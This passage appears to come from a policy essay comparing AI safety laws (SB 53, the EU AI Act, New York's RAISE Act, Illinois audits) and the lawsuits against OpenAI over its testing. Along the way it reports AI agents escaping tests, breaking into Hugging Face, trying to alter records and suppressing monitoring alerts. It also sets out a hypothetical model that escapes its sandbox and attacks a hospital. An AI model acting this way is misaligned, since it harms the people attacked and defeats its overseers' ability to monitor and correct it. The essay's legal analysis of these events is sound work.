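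The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows how much lawmakers gave up to pass the bill. Earlier versions required independent audits from 2030, set penalties of up to $10 million and made risk assessments for internal models subject to public disclosure. The final act drops the audits, caps penalties at $1 million per violation and makes the assessments confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

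The maximum penalty would be a minor expense for a leading developer. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 averaged about $1 million every half hour. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the compute cost of training if a model caused serious harm, or up to $70 million for the $700 million run calculated earlier. Newsom objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by concentrating on the largest models.

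Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the act's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and a model above the threshold, but nothing to sell, could ignore the reporting duty without facing even the smaller penalty. Outsiders also know least about this kind of developer.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act with ten principles for governing AI and judged it a foundational but limited law that aligns with them only partly or vaguely. That seems right for internal models. The act gives the state a legal way to get information about them, but lets developers decide much of what that information contains.

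### Does European law cover unreleased models?

The EU's AI Act has higher penalties and a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

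Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all, though the act still binds it. The code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that run from the moment a company learns of the model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
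- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies before a model reaches the European market. Those who think it doesn't point out that the act's duties fall on companies that place a model on that market, and that a separate clause excludes research, testing and development before that point. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, adds that a company's own model does not count as on the market if it is used only for internal processes. A model that staff use only in San Francisco seems even less likely to be covered.

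Supporters of a broader reading cite the same recital, because its exception applies only under two conditions. The internal process must not be essential to providing a product or service to others, and it must not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe could fail the first condition. Under another recital, providers should assess risks over a model's entire life, and the notification rule can apply before training ends. The code also calls for signatories to evaluate models during development.

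The broad reading is most convincing for a model that later goes on sale in Europe, because the company will have to explain how it handled the risks before then. It is least convincing for a model that a company never intends to sell, such as the research model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in. Only a court can settle the question, and until one does, a developer has some reason to keep its most worrying model off the European market.

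### New York, Illinois and a voluntary accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite much of it to match SB 53, so it too covers large developers' safety frameworks and the risks of internal use. It differs mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents and how the law is enforced. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

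| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Report an incident within | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours |
| Internal models | Covered, mostly in confidence | Disputed | Covered |
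| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $3 million for a repeat violation |

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, an idea California dropped. An audit could catch a developer that leaves its worst results out of a summary, which neither California's office nor the public could detect from the summary alone. How much the audits catch will depend on whether auditors can examine unreleased models and, as the Gujarat experiment suggests, on who chooses and pays the auditors.

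President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not a law and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could examine a company's internal models under the accord sooner than under Illinois' audits if the company gives them access, but a company that refuses would pay no fine.

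A voluntary promise can have legal effects. American consumer-protection law prohibits companies from misleading the public, so a developer that advertises controls it doesn't have may be breaking the law even if no law required the controls. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

### An accident with an unreleased model

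Suppose a large Californian developer is testing an unreleased model. On 1 March 2027 the model escapes its sandbox and disables computers at a hospital in New York. The company discovers this on 10 March. Whom must it tell, and by when?

California probably doesn't require a company to report an AI incident that hurts nobody and causes $20 million in damage. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and $20 million is far below the $1 billion in the definition of that risk.

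The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count. If the model in the example had falsified its logs to hide the escape, the company would find it much harder to argue that no report was due. The Hugging Face break-in raises the same question, because the agents injured nobody but tried to alter records of what they had done.

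If a patient were injured because the computers failed, California would require the company to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of the discovery, by 25 March. If the attack still put patients in imminent danger, the company would also have to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's deadline would be 13 March if the state's law applied to a model developed and run elsewhere and the company recognised the incident as such on the day it discovered it.

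In Europe, the company's duties would depend on whether the rules cover unreleased models, which is disputed. If they don't, the company would not have to report anything to the Commission. If they do, a company following the code would report the injury by 25 March, or within two days if the failure counted as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code would also apply if nobody was hurt, provided that $20 million counts as serious harm to property.

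SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the hospital or the public. A data-breach law may require the hospital to notify patients whose records the model opened, but the hospital may not know who attacked it, just as Hugging Face at first did not. The public would probably learn of the case only as part of a total in the anonymised annual incident report that California's office must produce from January 2027.

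In the example, nine days pass before any deadline starts to run. The long delays of 2026 also came before the companies noticed the intrusions, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference. These deadlines don't penalize a company for failing to look, so a developer that monitors its tests poorly will have less to report. An audit could check how well the developer monitors them.

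### Enforcement so far

Campaigners have twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation was over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The second came in September, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Both are accusations by outsiders, and only the attorney general can sue a company for the act's penalties. But the Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had put its commitments in writing, as SB 53 requires.

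The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The agency can demand internal documents and sue companies over deceptive claims, but opening an inquiry does not mean it has found that anybody broke the law. The European Commission has also sent requests for information. Under the AI Act, it can fine a provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer.

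State attorneys general have pressed hardest for answers about the events of July. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office announced a joint demand for information in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The office wrote that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but the company had been testing it internally. The mistake matters because many legal duties depend on whether a model has been released.

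California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served the company with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the break-in.

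The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes the state's charge that OpenAI withheld details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If these accusations are true, the state learned little from its subpoenas that wasn't already public, and it needed a lawsuit to learn more.

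OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has identified. He said OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Evidence from outside the lawsuit supports some of the allegations. OpenAI acknowledged the early signals in its August report, and nobody disputes that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The court must still decide whether the company knowingly endangered the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the often-repeated figure of 80 incidents refers to cases in which, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents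 during testing, so the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

The state makes two claims, one under its Unfair Competition Law and one under its public nuisance law. Both are general laws that apply whether or not a company has released a product, so the suit can cover a model that was never released. A public nuisance harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, and usually involves something like pollution. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI could answer that most of that harm is hypothetical.

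California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of any profits from unlawful conduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the penalties would come to only $400,000. But it could count differently: in a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, California's courts found about 240,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson and set a penalty of $302 million. An order on how OpenAI must test its models could still matter more than the money.

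Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profits brought their own case under the same competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Much of its introduction relies on press reports and on warnings about AI from the companies' executives. This case looks harder to win than the state's, because a chief executive's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is poor evidence that a particular company broke the law.

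Lawsuits can reveal a good deal even if the plaintiffs lose, because each side can usually demand documents from the other. OpenAI's early emails about openness became public that way. The law also makes share prospectuses available. The non-profits' complaint quotes Anthropic's prospectus of 10 November, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

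### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Opponents of these laws worry first about cost. Much of what SB 53 requires is paperwork that leading developers already produce, and a system card can serve as the release report. If compliance took a team of 20 people and cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for the smallest company the act counts as "large" and a negligible share for OpenAI. Annual audits would cost more, partly because so few people can do them.

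The same figures are behind the worry that regulation entrenches large firms, since a fixed cost is a greater burden for a small company. California's revenue threshold largely addresses this by requiring smaller frontier developers to publish only basic facts about their models. But the lighter requirements also apply to well-funded companies with little revenue. A threshold based on spending on compute would cover those companies and still protect small start-ups.

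Leaks are a more serious danger. An office that collects summaries from every frontier developer is an attractive target for spies, and a state emergency agency may not be as well protected as the companies. Under SB 53, only officials who need the information may see it, and developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These rules are stricter than most agreements between developers and evaluators. Officials, like outside reviewers, could also read the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises.

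Some companies object to disclosure itself. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which makes developers reveal information about their training data. *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The trade-secrets argument has some force when a law makes a company tell its rivals what its data contains, but much less when the law requires a confidential report to the state that a model has injured someone.

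Compulsory reporting could also make companies less candid. In its complaint, California uses OpenAI's own admissions against it, including the 80 incidents and, according to the Associated Press, an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer to investigate less and write less down. Aviation regulators faced the same problem, and in the United States, pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of the rules to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. AI law could similarly reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and increase them for those that conceal incidents.

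The industry's favourite argument for a single national law is that state rules conflict. A developer could face a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents in California, a 72-hour deadline in New York and an audit in Illinois, each with its own definitions. The conflict is mild for now, because New York copied much of California's law and a company can satisfy both deadlines by meeting the shorter one. It will get worse if more states write their own rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but striking down those laws would not create a national one. California's SB 53 already allows a better solution, which is for the state to let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.
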